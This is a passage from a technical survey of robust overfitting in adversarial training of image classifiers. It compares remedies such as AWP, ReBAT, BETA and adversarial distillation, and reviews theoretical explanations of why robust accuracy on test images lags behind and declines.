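| AWP | 56.9 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 1.7 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Weight clipping | 61.0 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 0.0 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
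| Extra unlabelled images | 56.8 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

The test accuracies come from only 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Does sharpness cause the decline?

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) flattens the loss landscape and nearly removes the decline in robust test accuracy, but it also stops the network from fitting its training images closely. Robust training accuracy ended at 56.9 per cent with AWP, against 89.3 per cent with plain adversarial training. Either change could explain the improvement, so the result does not establish that sharpness causes the decline.

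The other methods don't separate the two explanations. Of the 19 training methods that Stutz and colleagues list, all those with a gap below 2 points ended with a robust training accuracy of 70 per cent or less and an average-case sharpness below 0.5, while all those with a gap above 4 points ended with an accuracy of at least 79 per cent and a sharpness of at least 0.65.

Worst-case sharpness, which AWP directly targets, is a poorer predictor of decline. The networks trained with label smoothing and AWP were almost equally sharp by this measure, but their gaps were 7.2 and 0.7 points respectively. The network with clipped weights was much sharper than either and didn't decline at all. Among the networks that did decline, average-case sharpness is a weak predictor of how far they declined. The SiLU network was more than twice as sharp by that measure as the one with label smoothing but declined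 slightly less.

Sharpness probably accompanies the decline because both result from fitting the training images closely. If a network memorises individual attacked images by setting its weights very precisely, a small change to the weights will undo some of that fit and raise the loss steeply. To show that sharpness itself does harm, an experiment would have to compare networks that fit their training images equally well but differ in sharpness.

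### Weight averaging and self-distillation

Weight averaging makes predictions with a running average of the weights, which partly cancels the noise of individual updates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined it with self-distillation in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening*. They trained one network adversarially and another on unaltered images. They then trained a third network of the same design to match both networks' soft labels and the original hard labels, and averaged its weights.

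*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023; not the Wang and colleagues who trained on generated images) compared weight averaging alone with weight averaging plus distillation. On a ResNet-18, averaging alone raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the gap between best and final accuracy was 6.1 points, slightly wider than the 5.2 points of plain training. Adding distillation cut the gap to 0.4 points, with a best accuracy of 49.8 per cent. Averaging therefore seems to raise the peak, and distillation seems to prevent the decline.

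The comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of distillation and averaging, because it has no run with distillation alone and the two kinds of averaging differ. The averaging-only run keeps 99.9 per cent of the old average at each update. If the trainer updates the average after every batch, it mostly reflects the last two or three epochs, so it soon declines along with the network. Chen and colleagues' method averages networks from epoch 105 onwards equally, so its average would change more slowly. However, weight averaging also left a gap of 7 points in the experiment by Stutz and colleagues.

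Because distillation changes the labels, this result agrees with the experiments in which soft labels narrowed the gap, and the combination is only partly a change to the optimisation. With the two preliminary networks, each epoch takes about 2.2 times as long as in plain adversarial training.

### The minimax-game account

Wang and colleagues explain robust overfitting as a loss of balance between the trainer and the attacker. At a high learning rate, the trainer can't fit many of the attacked images, and robust accuracy holds steady. Cutting the rate lets the trainer fit these images one by one but doesn't make the attacker any stronger.

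In their ResNet-18 runs, robust accuracy didn't decline while the learning rate stayed at 0.1. Whenever they cut it, the decline began at once, and larger cuts produced larger declines. But robust accuracy can also decline without a cut, as Rice and colleagues found on SVHN. On this account, robust accuracy declines when the trainer can fit the attacked images, and cutting the learning rate is only one way to make that possible.

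The account also explains how fitting training images can make test images easier to attack. Suppose an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a training photograph of a cat, and the network at first answers "dog". After the learning-rate cut, it learns to answer "cat", partly by treating those patterns as signs of a cat. An unseen photograph of a dog already contains dog-like patterns, so an attacker may be able to change the answer to "cat" just by strengthening them.

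Wang and colleagues tested several parts of this explanation:

- To check that attacks add real class patterns, they took attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 and relabelled them with the wrong answers. After ordinary training on these images, the network still classified more than 55 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. With random labels, it managed about 10 per cent.
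- To check for memorisation, they showed images misclassified at epoch 60 to later checkpoints. Without a cut, those checkpoints classified fewer than 25 per cent correctly. After a cut, they classified most of them correctly.
- If the network mistook training cats for dogs before the cut, it should mistake more test dogs for cats afterwards. Across pairs of classes, this correlation grew steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one.
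- Successful attacks on test images should need fewer patterns from the wrong class. When they showed such images to the network from epoch 60, it recognised the wrong class less and less often as the decline went on.

The reversed errors are the strongest of these results, since few other explanations would predict which pairs of classes get worse. But they don't show how much of the decline comes from such errors. This explanation also overlaps with the label-noise one, since in both the network learns to label dog-like patterns "cat".

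In these runs the decline was worst at a perturbation limit of around 10/255. Weak attacks add few harmful patterns, and very strong attacks make those patterns too hard to memorise.

### Restoring the balance

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, ReBAT, weakens the trainer after the cut. It divides the learning rate by about 1.5 instead of 10 and adds a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=L(f_\theta(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_{\bar\theta}(x')\big), \qquad \bar\theta\leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta+0.001\,\theta$$

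KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The extra term keeps the current network's predictions on attacked images, f_θ(x′), close to those of the averaged network, which is also the one they test. The next table separates the effects of the smaller cut and the extra term for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

| Learning rate divided by | Extra term | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap |
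|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 |
| 10 | Yes | 50.56 | 48.98 | 1.58 |
| 4 | No | 50.38 | 46.95 | 3.43 |
| 1.5 | No | 50.81 | 50.58 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | Yes | 51.13 | 51.22 | −0.09 |

The smaller cut removes nearly all of the decline without the extra term, which then adds only 0.3 points to the best accuracy and 0.6 to the final one. (Gaps can be slightly negative here because the best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under PGD on held-out images.)

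This seems to conflict with Rice and colleagues' finding that a small cut in the learning rate lowers the peak in robust accuracy and doesn't prevent the decline, but they didn't average the weights. Averaging probably reduces the noise in the weights as a large cut does, but without letting the network memorise, so the learning rate can stay high. Consistent with this, ReBAT ended with about 65 per cent robust accuracy on the training images, against more than 80 per cent for plain training.

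With ReBAT, longer training can also improve robustness, rather than only postponing the decline past epoch 200. When Wang and colleagues combined ReBAT with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, extending training to 500 epochs raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.2 to 51.3 per cent. Weight averaging with CutMix gained only 0.1 points from the same extension.

Strengthening the attacker is another way to restore the balance. With weight averaging and the usual tenfold cut in the learning rate, raising the training perturbation limit from 8/255 to 12/255 after the cut narrowed the gap from 6.1 to 3.3 points and raised the best accuracy by about a point. Raising the limit to 16/255 narrowed the gap to 1.1 points but did not improve the best accuracy over 8/255. ReBAT++ is ReBAT with the limit raised to 10/255 after the cut.

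### BETA and the attacker's objective

In the min-max objective, the attacker and the trainer use the same loss. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that cross-entropy suits the trainer but not the attacker, because an attack can raise it without causing a misclassification.

Suppose there are ten classes. One altered version of an image gets a probability of 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for one other and 0.10 for each of the rest. Its cross-entropy loss is 2.21, yet the network still classifies it correctly. Another version gets 0.49 for the correct class and 0.51 for a wrong one, so the network misclassifies it, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first version and miss the adversarial example.

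For each wrong class, the BETA (best targeted attack) method looks for the permitted change to the image that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. It then keeps the change with the largest difference. If this difference is positive, the classifier's answer is wrong, so a perfect search would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. Training then lowers the classifier's cross-entropy on the resulting images. With nine wrong classes, a 10-step attack on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 90 gradient calculations instead of 10.

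Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with BETA, using 10 steps for each. Accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack fell from 45.9 to 39.5 per cent with PGD training, but only from 45.2 to 45.0 per cent with BETA training. They conclude that BETA eliminates robust overfitting and that the decline comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective.

The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. They tested with FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, 10-step BETA, and APGD (the self-adjusting version of PGD), but they report no AutoAttack results for networks trained with BETA. Under APGD, the PGD-trained network fell by only 1.7 points, from 44.4 to 42.6 per cent, so there was far less decline to eliminate. Its final checkpoint also scored higher under APGD than under 40-step PGD, which is odd because APGD is normally the stronger attack.

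The main text also doesn't state the total number of training epochs, though it gives epoch 100 for the first learning rate cut and shows learning curves that continue past it. The PGD-trained network is a weak baseline. Its best accuracy under 10-step PGD was 46.7 per cent, while Rice and colleagues reached 53.3 per cent with a similar network.

A poorly chosen attack objective can't be the whole cause of the decline, because ReBAT and large sets of generated images prevent it without using BETA's objective. BETA may work for the same reason as a larger perturbation limit, by making the training images harder to fit. Training against PGD with as many gradient calculations as BETA uses would help show whether the objective itself matters.

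### Best and final checkpoints compared

The table shows the main results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The AutoAttack figures come from Wang and colleagues and the 40-step PGD figures from Robey and colleagues, so rows with different attacks are not directly comparable.

| Network and attack | Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Plain adversarial training | 47.51 | 42.31 | 5.20 | 84.67 |
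| | Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 | 84.94 |
| | Self-distillation and averaging | 49.82 | 49.37 | 0.45 | 84.48 |
| | AWP | 50.09 | 49.85 | 0.24 | 80.62 |
| | ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | −0.09 | 81.91 |
| | ReBAT++ | 51.49 | 51.39 | 0.10 | 78.85 |
| Wide ResNet, AutoAttack | Plain adversarial training | 51.94 | 45.87 | 6.07 | 87.04 |
| | Weight averaging | 52.65 | 46.34 | 6.31 | 87.12 |
| | Self-distillation and averaging | 53.59 | 53.55 | 0.04 | 88.21 |
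| | AWP | 53.32 | 53.38 | −0.06 | 85.61 |
| | ReBAT | 54.78 | 54.80 | −0.02 | 85.52 |
| ResNet-18, 40-step PGD | Plain adversarial training | 45.91 | 39.45 | 6.46 | 83.21 |
| | BETA, 10 steps | 45.22 | 45.00 | 0.22 | 85.30 |
| | BETA, 20 steps | 49.20 | 48.70 | 0.50 | 81.72 |

A method can raise peak robustness without preventing the later decline, as weight averaging does. Ten-step BETA prevents the decline but doesn't raise the peak, so early stopping would give about the same robustness. AWP, ReBAT and the combination of self-distillation and averaging do both, though more of their final improvement comes from preventing the decline. AWP, for example, improved ResNet-18's best checkpoint by 2.6 points and its final one by 7.5.

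Twenty-step BETA seems to raise the peak by 3.3 points, but the improvement was only 0.9 points under APGD. ReBAT's lead of about a point over AWP also calls for some caution, because Wang and colleagues chose ReBAT's settings separately for each network but used published settings for the other methods.

Some of these gains came with lower clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, final clean accuracy was 4.1 points lower with AWP than with plain adversarial training and 5.8 points lower with ReBAT++, but only 0.2 points lower with self-distillation and averaging. A teacher trained on unaltered images probably helps this last method preserve clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues added such a teacher to ReBAT, final clean accuracy rose from 81.9 to 83.6 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 0.2 points.

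## Mathematical models in which robust accuracy lags behind clean accuracy

Experiments can show which changes to training reduce the decline in robust accuracy, but they are less good at showing why a network that withstands attacks on its training images fails on new ones. Several groups have proved that such failures can or must happen in simplified settings. Many of their papers use "robust overfitting" for any large gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy. A network can have such a gap without its robust test accuracy falling during training, so a proof of the gap doesn't necessarily explain the decline.

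### A classifier that stores its training labels

The simplest example is a classifier that Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, built by hand. Near each training image it returns the stored label, and everywhere else it follows an ordinary rule g that is right on unaltered images but easy to attack:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon \text{ for some training image } x_i\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

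Let g be the toy classifier that tells cats from dogs by a weighted sum of 3,072 colour values. Suppose it classifies every unaltered photograph correctly, but all its scores lie within 0.96 of zero, so changing every value by 8/255 can always reverse the answer. Suppose also that every cat photograph differs from every dog photograph by more than 16/255 in at least one value. Li and Li make a similar assumption about the distance between classes and cite evidence that real image data meet it.

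Robust training accuracy is then 100 per cent. An attack can move a stored cat photograph by at most 8/255, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

Clean test accuracy is also 100 per cent. A new photograph will hardly ever lie within 8/255 of a stored one in all 3,072 values, so the classifier normally uses the weighted sum, which gives the correct label. If the new photograph is that close, the stored label is also correct, because a photograph of the other class would be further away.

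If a new cat photograph has a score of +0.60, the attack lowers it to −0.36. The classifier then labels the altered image "dog", unless it is close to a stored photograph. The same attack works on almost every new photograph, so robust test accuracy is close to zero.

If an attacked test image lands within 8/255 of a stored photograph, the original test image was within 16/255 of it, so the two belong to the same class and the stored label is correct. Robust test accuracy is therefore at least as high as it would be with the weighted sum alone. This construction can explain a gap of nearly 100 points, but not a decline in robust test accuracy. Memorisation can cause a decline only if it changes the network's answers on images far from the memorised ones. This seemed to happen when networks that had learned to call dog-like patterns "cat" began to mistake new dogs for cats.

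### Storing labels takes a smaller network than being robust

Li and Li prove that if a network of moderate size can classify unaltered images, adding about N × D parameters is enough to turn it into a stored-label classifier, where N is the number of training images and D is the number of input values per image. The extra parameters let the network measure the distance from an image to each stored training image. For CIFAR-10, this means adding about 154 million parameters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

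A truly robust classifier can need far more parameters. Li and Li prove that for some data, any network whose parameter count is less than exponential in D misclassifies at least a fixed share of test inputs under attack. They suggest that this difference in the number of parameters needed may lead adversarial training towards memorisation.

But the exponential requirement is a worst case. It applies to some distribution of data that satisfies the assumptions, and photographs may be much easier. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images have passed 73 per cent robust accuracy without being exponentially large. Also, even if the stored-label solution needs few parameters, training may not find it.

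Li and Li's experiments support the milder claim that resisting attacks takes more capacity than classifying unaltered images, even on the training set. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, small networks learned to classify accurately in ordinary training but gave every image the same label in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the robust training accuracy of a 34-layer Wide ResNet rose from 64.2 per cent at the basic width to 99.6 per cent at ten times that width.

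### Three stages of training in a two-layer network

To find out whether training leads to memorisation, Li and Li analysed a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data with two classes. In each input, one patch contains the signal, a fixed pattern whose sign gives the class, and the other patches contain random noise. The attacker can change only the signal patch and can remove nearly all, but not all, of the signal. A classifier that used only the signal would therefore still be perfectly robust.

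The network trains on a weighted mix of the loss on unaltered inputs and the loss on attacked ones. Its training goes through three stages:

1. The network learns part of the signal, which soon lets it classify unaltered inputs.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops. The attacked inputs contain too little of it to strengthen what the network has learned.
3. The network lowers its loss on the attacked inputs by memorising the noise in each one, which the attacker can't remove.

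The final network classifies unaltered test inputs by their signal and attacked training inputs by their noise. An attacked test input has almost no signal left, and its noise did not appear in the training data. As the dimension grows, clean test accuracy and robust training accuracy approach 100 per cent, while robust test accuracy is at most about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 98.5 per cent clean test accuracy, 100 per cent robust training accuracy and 17.5 per cent robust test accuracy. This result is weaker support than it looks because the signal strength and the attacker's limit were both 10. The attacker could therefore erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have exceeded 50 per cent robust test accuracy.

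The order of the stages resembles the CIFAR-10 learning curve, with useful features learned first and memorisation later. However, the theorem describes only the network at the end of training. Li and Li have proved that there is a gap and shown a plausible way for it to arise, but they have not proved that robust test accuracy declines during training. It might have been higher after the first stage, or near 50 per cent throughout.

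Lee and Chung prove a similar result for data in which a small share of the training examples contain no signal that the network can learn. The network learns the signal in the other examples but memorises the noise in at least one of the unlearnable ones. It too ends with near-perfect robust training accuracy and a robust test accuracy of at most about 50 per cent. The result links memorisation to examples that the network can't classify robustly in any other way, but it again applies only to the final network.

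*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that, under suitable conditions on data quality, class separation and the perturbation limit, infinitely many large networks fit their attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked test data. The proof constructs these networks but doesn't show that training would find them. Together with Li and Li's construction, this result implies that robust training accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a network is robust on new images.

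### Robustness can require more data

A training set may be too small for even the best possible training method to learn a robust classifier. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a model with two classes, whose points are scattered around the centres θ and −θ with Gaussian noise. θ has d coordinates with a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4), so it can be several times as large as the coordinates of θ.

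One training example is enough for high clean accuracy, for instance when d = 3,072, σ = 3.7 and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. The learner multiplies its one example by the label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example from the positive class, the score averages about 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 800, so it is almost always above zero and clean accuracy exceeds 99.9 per cent.

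Most of each weight is noise, but over thousands of coordinates the noise largely cancels. An attacker can stop it cancelling by moving every coordinate in whichever direction lowers the score. The weights have an average size of about 3.1, so a change of 0.25 per coordinate lowers the score by about 2,360. That leaves an average score of roughly 710, which is less than one standard deviation above zero, so accuracy falls to about 80 per cent. Averaging five examples halves the average size of the weights, to about 1.6, and the same attack then hardly ever succeeds.

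The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. With 150,528 inputs, as in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and σ again set to half of d^(1/4), the attack would defeat a classifier learned from one example almost every time. In general, the number of examples n needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for perturbation limits ε in a range up to 1/4, where c and c′ are constants. The square root of 3,072 is about 55. This shows how the requirement grows with dimension, and doesn't mean that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times as many photographs. The constants, the logarithm and ε² all affect the number, and photographs don't form two Gaussian clouds.

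The lower bound holds for every learning method, including neural networks of any size. With too few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is so small in each coordinate that the attacker can subtract it entirely. The learner then cannot tell the two classes apart, so its expected robust accuracy is at most about 50 per cent.

But the requirement depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input is either +1 or −1. Rounding each input to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robust accuracy as well. Schmidt and colleagues saw the same contrast in real images. Adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

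This theory fits the experiments in which extra images raised robust accuracy. It offers an explanation for why robust accuracy lags behind clean accuracy, and for the gap of about 50 points that Schmidt and colleagues measured between robust training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10. But a shortage of data can't by itself explain why robust accuracy falls between epoch 100 and epoch 200, because the number of training images stays the same.

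### A perfect fit can do harm without label noise

Wrong or unsuitable labels are not the only reason that a close fit does harm. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that fitting perfectly correct labels can also do harm, even in linear models.

Their first model is linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The correct answer depends on only one direction of the input, and the attacker can move the input only in the other directions, so an attack never changes the correct answer. When the input has more dimensions than there are training examples, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest norm.

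Let a be the error in the weight along the direction that matters, and b the total size of the weights in all the directions that don't. For normally distributed inputs, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{clean}=a^2+b^2,\qquad \text{robust}=a^2+(1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2+\epsilon b\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

Only b gives the attacker anything to exploit. A penalty on large weights makes a worse, because the model underestimates the true effect, but it also shrinks b. With twice as many inputs as examples and ε = 0.4, the formulas of Donhauser and colleagues give these values, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1:

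| Model | a² | b² | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Penalty of strength 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The penalty slightly increases the clean error and slightly reduces the robust error. With eight times as many inputs as examples, the perfect fit has a robust error of 1.09, which is worse than always predicting zero.

Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a penalty on the weights. Robust error in this model can therefore get worse late in training, even though the model is trained only on unaltered inputs.

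The second model is closer to adversarial training of a classifier. Donhauser and colleagues trained a linear classifier on attacked examples, which allowed a direct test of the label-noise explanation. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, attacks pushed about 8 per cent of the examples across the true boundary between the classes, which made their labels wrong. The researchers then allowed only attacks that couldn't cross that boundary, so every label stayed correct. Robust error was about the same, and a penalty on large weights reduced it in both cases.

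Their explanation, which they support with simulations but don't prove, is that training to the end spreads the classifier's weights over many inputs. Such training maximises the margin of the training example closest to the boundary. In high dimensions the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so raising every margin requires some weight on many inputs. Only one input determines the true label in this model, and the weights on the others let an attacker change the classifier's output by perturbing those inputs too.

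Flipping enough training labels could even lower the classifier's robust error, because it made a perfect fit impossible and so kept the classifier away from the maximum-margin solution. A well-chosen penalty still worked better.

A perfect fit can therefore damage robustness even without label noise. This rules out the strongest version of the label-noise explanation, in which fitting correct labels closely would be harmless. It doesn't show how much unsuitable labels contribute to the decline on photographs, where adapting the labels to each image nearly eliminated it.

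The second model also comes closest to showing robust overfitting. When Donhauser and colleagues ran gradient descent on 1,000 examples with 8,000 inputs, the classifier's robust error was lower partway through training than at the end. They leave a formal proof to future work. The match with real networks is incomplete, because the classifier's clean error was also lower partway through, whereas clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly as robust accuracy fell.

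These results concern only the perfect fits that gradient descent reaches. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that earlier theory on these fits leaves open whether other perfect fits would be more robust.

### Stability bounds

Stability analyses seem better suited to explaining a decline because their formulas include the number of training steps. They compare two training runs on datasets that differ in a single example. If the runs end with nearly the same parameters, no single example can have had much influence, so the loss on new data must be close to the loss on the training data.

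Suppose two training runs use datasets of n examples that differ in only one example. With a convex loss, a step of ordinary training on a shared example doesn't move the two runs' parameters further apart. Only steps on the differing example do, and each run picks that example about once every n steps. In adversarial training, steps on shared examples can also move the parameters apart, because a slight difference in parameters can make the attack produce a quite different altered image, and therefore a different gradient.

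Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, add up both kinds of drift. After T steps at learning rate α, the robust loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

$$2\epsilon L_z L\,\alpha T+\frac{2\alpha T L^2}{n}+\frac{D^2}{\alpha T}+\alpha L^2$$

L limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and L_z limits how fast the loss gradient changes with the image. D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. The first term comes from the attacks and vanishes when ε is zero. The third term shrinks as training fits the data better, while the first two grow, so the bound falls and then rises. With L = D = 1, α = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the bound starts to rise after about 15,800 steps in ordinary training, but after only about 1,000 steps when attacks are strong enough to make 2εL_z equal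 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting. In their experiments with a constant learning rate, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger perturbation limits, as the bound suggests. But the bound is an upper bound, so it can rise while the loss stays level or falls. They also prove a lower bound on how far apart the parameters of the two runs can drift for specially chosen functions, but it doesn't show that the test loss rises.

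The bound also fits some of the experiments poorly. Its first term doesn't depend on the number of training images, so the bound would eventually rise even with unlimited data. In practice, a large enough set of generated images eliminated the decline, at least over 400 epochs. The first term also keeps growing with ε, whereas the measured decline shrank at the largest values. Averaging the weights halves the part of the bound that grows with training, but on its own it left the measured best-to-final gap about as large as before. These results don't contradict the mathematics, since the true loss can lie well below an upper bound, but they weaken the bound as an explanation of the decline.

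Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, remove the first term by adding a penalty that holds the parameters close to a reference point, and gradually moving that point towards the current parameters. The remaining bound grows with training time but shrinks with more data. They report that the method reduces robust overfitting in practice. This doesn't show that the removed term caused the overfitting, because the penalty also limits how closely the network can fit its training images.

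Other stability analyses extend the same reasoning. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) accounts for the data distribution, and its bounds also grow with the perturbation limit. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, study training spread across a network of computers. Their bound for convex losses grows with both the perturbation limit and the number of steps. These are also upper bounds, so they are compatible with a decline but don't prove one.

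### The law of robustness

A network's size also limits how smoothly it can fit noisy data. Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for functions with continuous outputs. Such a function needs about n × d parameters to fit n noisy examples with d input values each and still change only gradually as the input changes.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend this to classifiers, whose answers jump from one class to another. They measure robustness by the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. Suppose that no available classifier can be perfect on new data, for example because of label noise, and that a classifier with p parameters nevertheless fits its training data better than any could fit new data. Under further assumptions about the data, its average distance is then at most of the order of

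$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{n\,d}}$$

when d is large and p is at least n. With 3,072 inputs and as many parameters as training images, this is about 1/55 of what the formula allows with n × d parameters. For CIFAR-10, n × d is again about 154 million, though von Berg and colleagues note that d can stand for the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, which may be much smaller for photographs.

The result agrees with the finding that wider networks reach higher robust accuracy. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues also found that the distance increased with width. But the theory bounds the error on unaltered test data, not the error under attack. It also compares networks of different sizes, while a network that overfits loses robust accuracy without changing its number of parameters.

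More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to robust test error, for predictions of a number under squared loss. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², no function can have a test error below σ², and attacks can only increase the error. On the training data, a function can fit some of the noise. If its output changes by at most L per unit change in the input, an attack of size ρ can move each prediction by at most Lρ. The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

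$$\sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\text{clean training error}}+L\rho\Big)^2$$

With a noise variance of 0.04, a clean training error of 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, robust training error is at most 0.0225 and robust test error is at least 0.04, so the gap is at least 0.0175. Without label noise, the argument no longer guarantees a gap, so it can't explain the harm that Donhauser and colleagues found with correct labels. It also doesn't include training time. A network that has fitted the noise must have a gap, but its robust test error could have been just as high before it fitted the noise.

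More and colleagues also show that fitting the noise this closely requires L to grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate as in earlier work without attacks. For CIFAR-10, 50,000^(1/3,072) is only 1.004, so this rate barely requires a network to become less smooth as the training set grows. For functions with a small robust error, their bound on L also depends on the size of the attack.

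## Experiments in which a student model learns from a robust teacher

Lee and Chung prove that a network memorises noise in examples it can't otherwise classify, but their proof assumes hard labels. If a teacher network supplies the labels, whether the student memorises the noise depends on how confident the teacher is about those examples. A more robust teacher can supply worse labels than a less robust one.

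In adversarial distillation, a trainer attacks a student network and trains it to reproduce the soft labels of a teacher network that is already robust. Model extraction has the same structure, with the victim model as teacher and the extracted model as student. But a trainer using distillation usually owns the teacher and so has its full outputs and its original training images with their correct labels, while someone extracting a model may have neither.

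### The objectives of ARD, RSLAD and IAD

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced ARD, which minimises

$$\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x'),\,T^t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(S^t(x),\,y\big)$$

S and T are the student's and teacher's class probabilities, x is the unaltered image, and x′ is the altered one. The superscript t marks probabilities calculated at temperature t, and the factor t² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Most of the CIFAR-10 experiments use α = 1, which removes the second term.

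Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed hard labels altogether. Their method, RSLAD, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),\,T(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),\,T(x)\big)$$

Suppose the teacher assigns an unaltered photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". ARD and RSLAD both train the student to match these probabilities on an altered version of the photograph, but they alter it differently. ARD's attack pushes the student's prediction away from "cat", while RSLAD's searches for the version on which the student's prediction differs most from the teacher's probabilities.

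IAD, from Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, adds a term that ties the student to its own prediction on the unaltered image. With their CIFAR-10 settings, the version built on ARD (IAD-I) minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),\,T(x)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),\,S(x)\big), \qquad \gamma=1-T_y(x')^{0.1}$$

where T_y(x′) is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on the altered image. A second version, IAD-II, builds on the self-distillation method of Chen and colleagues.

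| Method | Network under attack | Attack moves the student away from | Image the teacher labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Student | Correct label | Unaltered |
| RSLAD | Student | Teacher's soft label | Unaltered |
| IAD-I | Student | Correct label | Unaltered (its answer on the altered image only sets γ) |
| IAD-II | Student | Correct label | Altered |

None of these methods needs the teacher's gradients, which a copier couldn't obtain, but they differ greatly in how many of the teacher's answers they need. Goldblum and colleagues point out that an ARD trainer can store the answers in advance. For CIFAR-10, that could mean 50,000 answers if the trainer reuses each image's answer for its cropped and flipped versions. After a 60-epoch warm-up, IAD-I needs a new answer for each altered image, which adds up to 7 million over the remaining 140 epochs.

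### Results with the full training set

Goldblum and colleagues first tried ordinary distillation, training the student to match the teacher on unaltered images only. The table compares this with ARD for MobileNetV2, a small network, on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentage accuracies under 20-step PGD.

| Teacher | Teacher | Student, unaltered images only | Student, ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 44.46 | 38.21 | 50.22 |
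| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 56.61 | 21.69 | 50.42 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.61 |

A student trained to match a robust teacher on unaltered images can inherit much of the teacher's robustness, but not reliably. One Wide ResNet teacher, trained with PGD, had 45.75 per cent robust accuracy, while its student had only 5.46 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a similar teacher had 28.36 per cent and its student 1.30 per cent. Using adversarially robust distillation (ARD) raised the student's robust accuracy to 27.64 per cent.

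Variety in the images also mattered. The first student in the table reached 38.21 per cent with random crops and flips, but 32.05 per cent without them. Using adversarial examples made against the teacher gave only slightly more, 38.33 per cent.

Most of the robustness in ARD comes from attacking the student during training, since even a teacher with no robustness produced a student with 44.61 per cent robust accuracy. PGD training with hard labels gave the same network 46.90 per cent, and a robust teacher added about 3.5 points to that.

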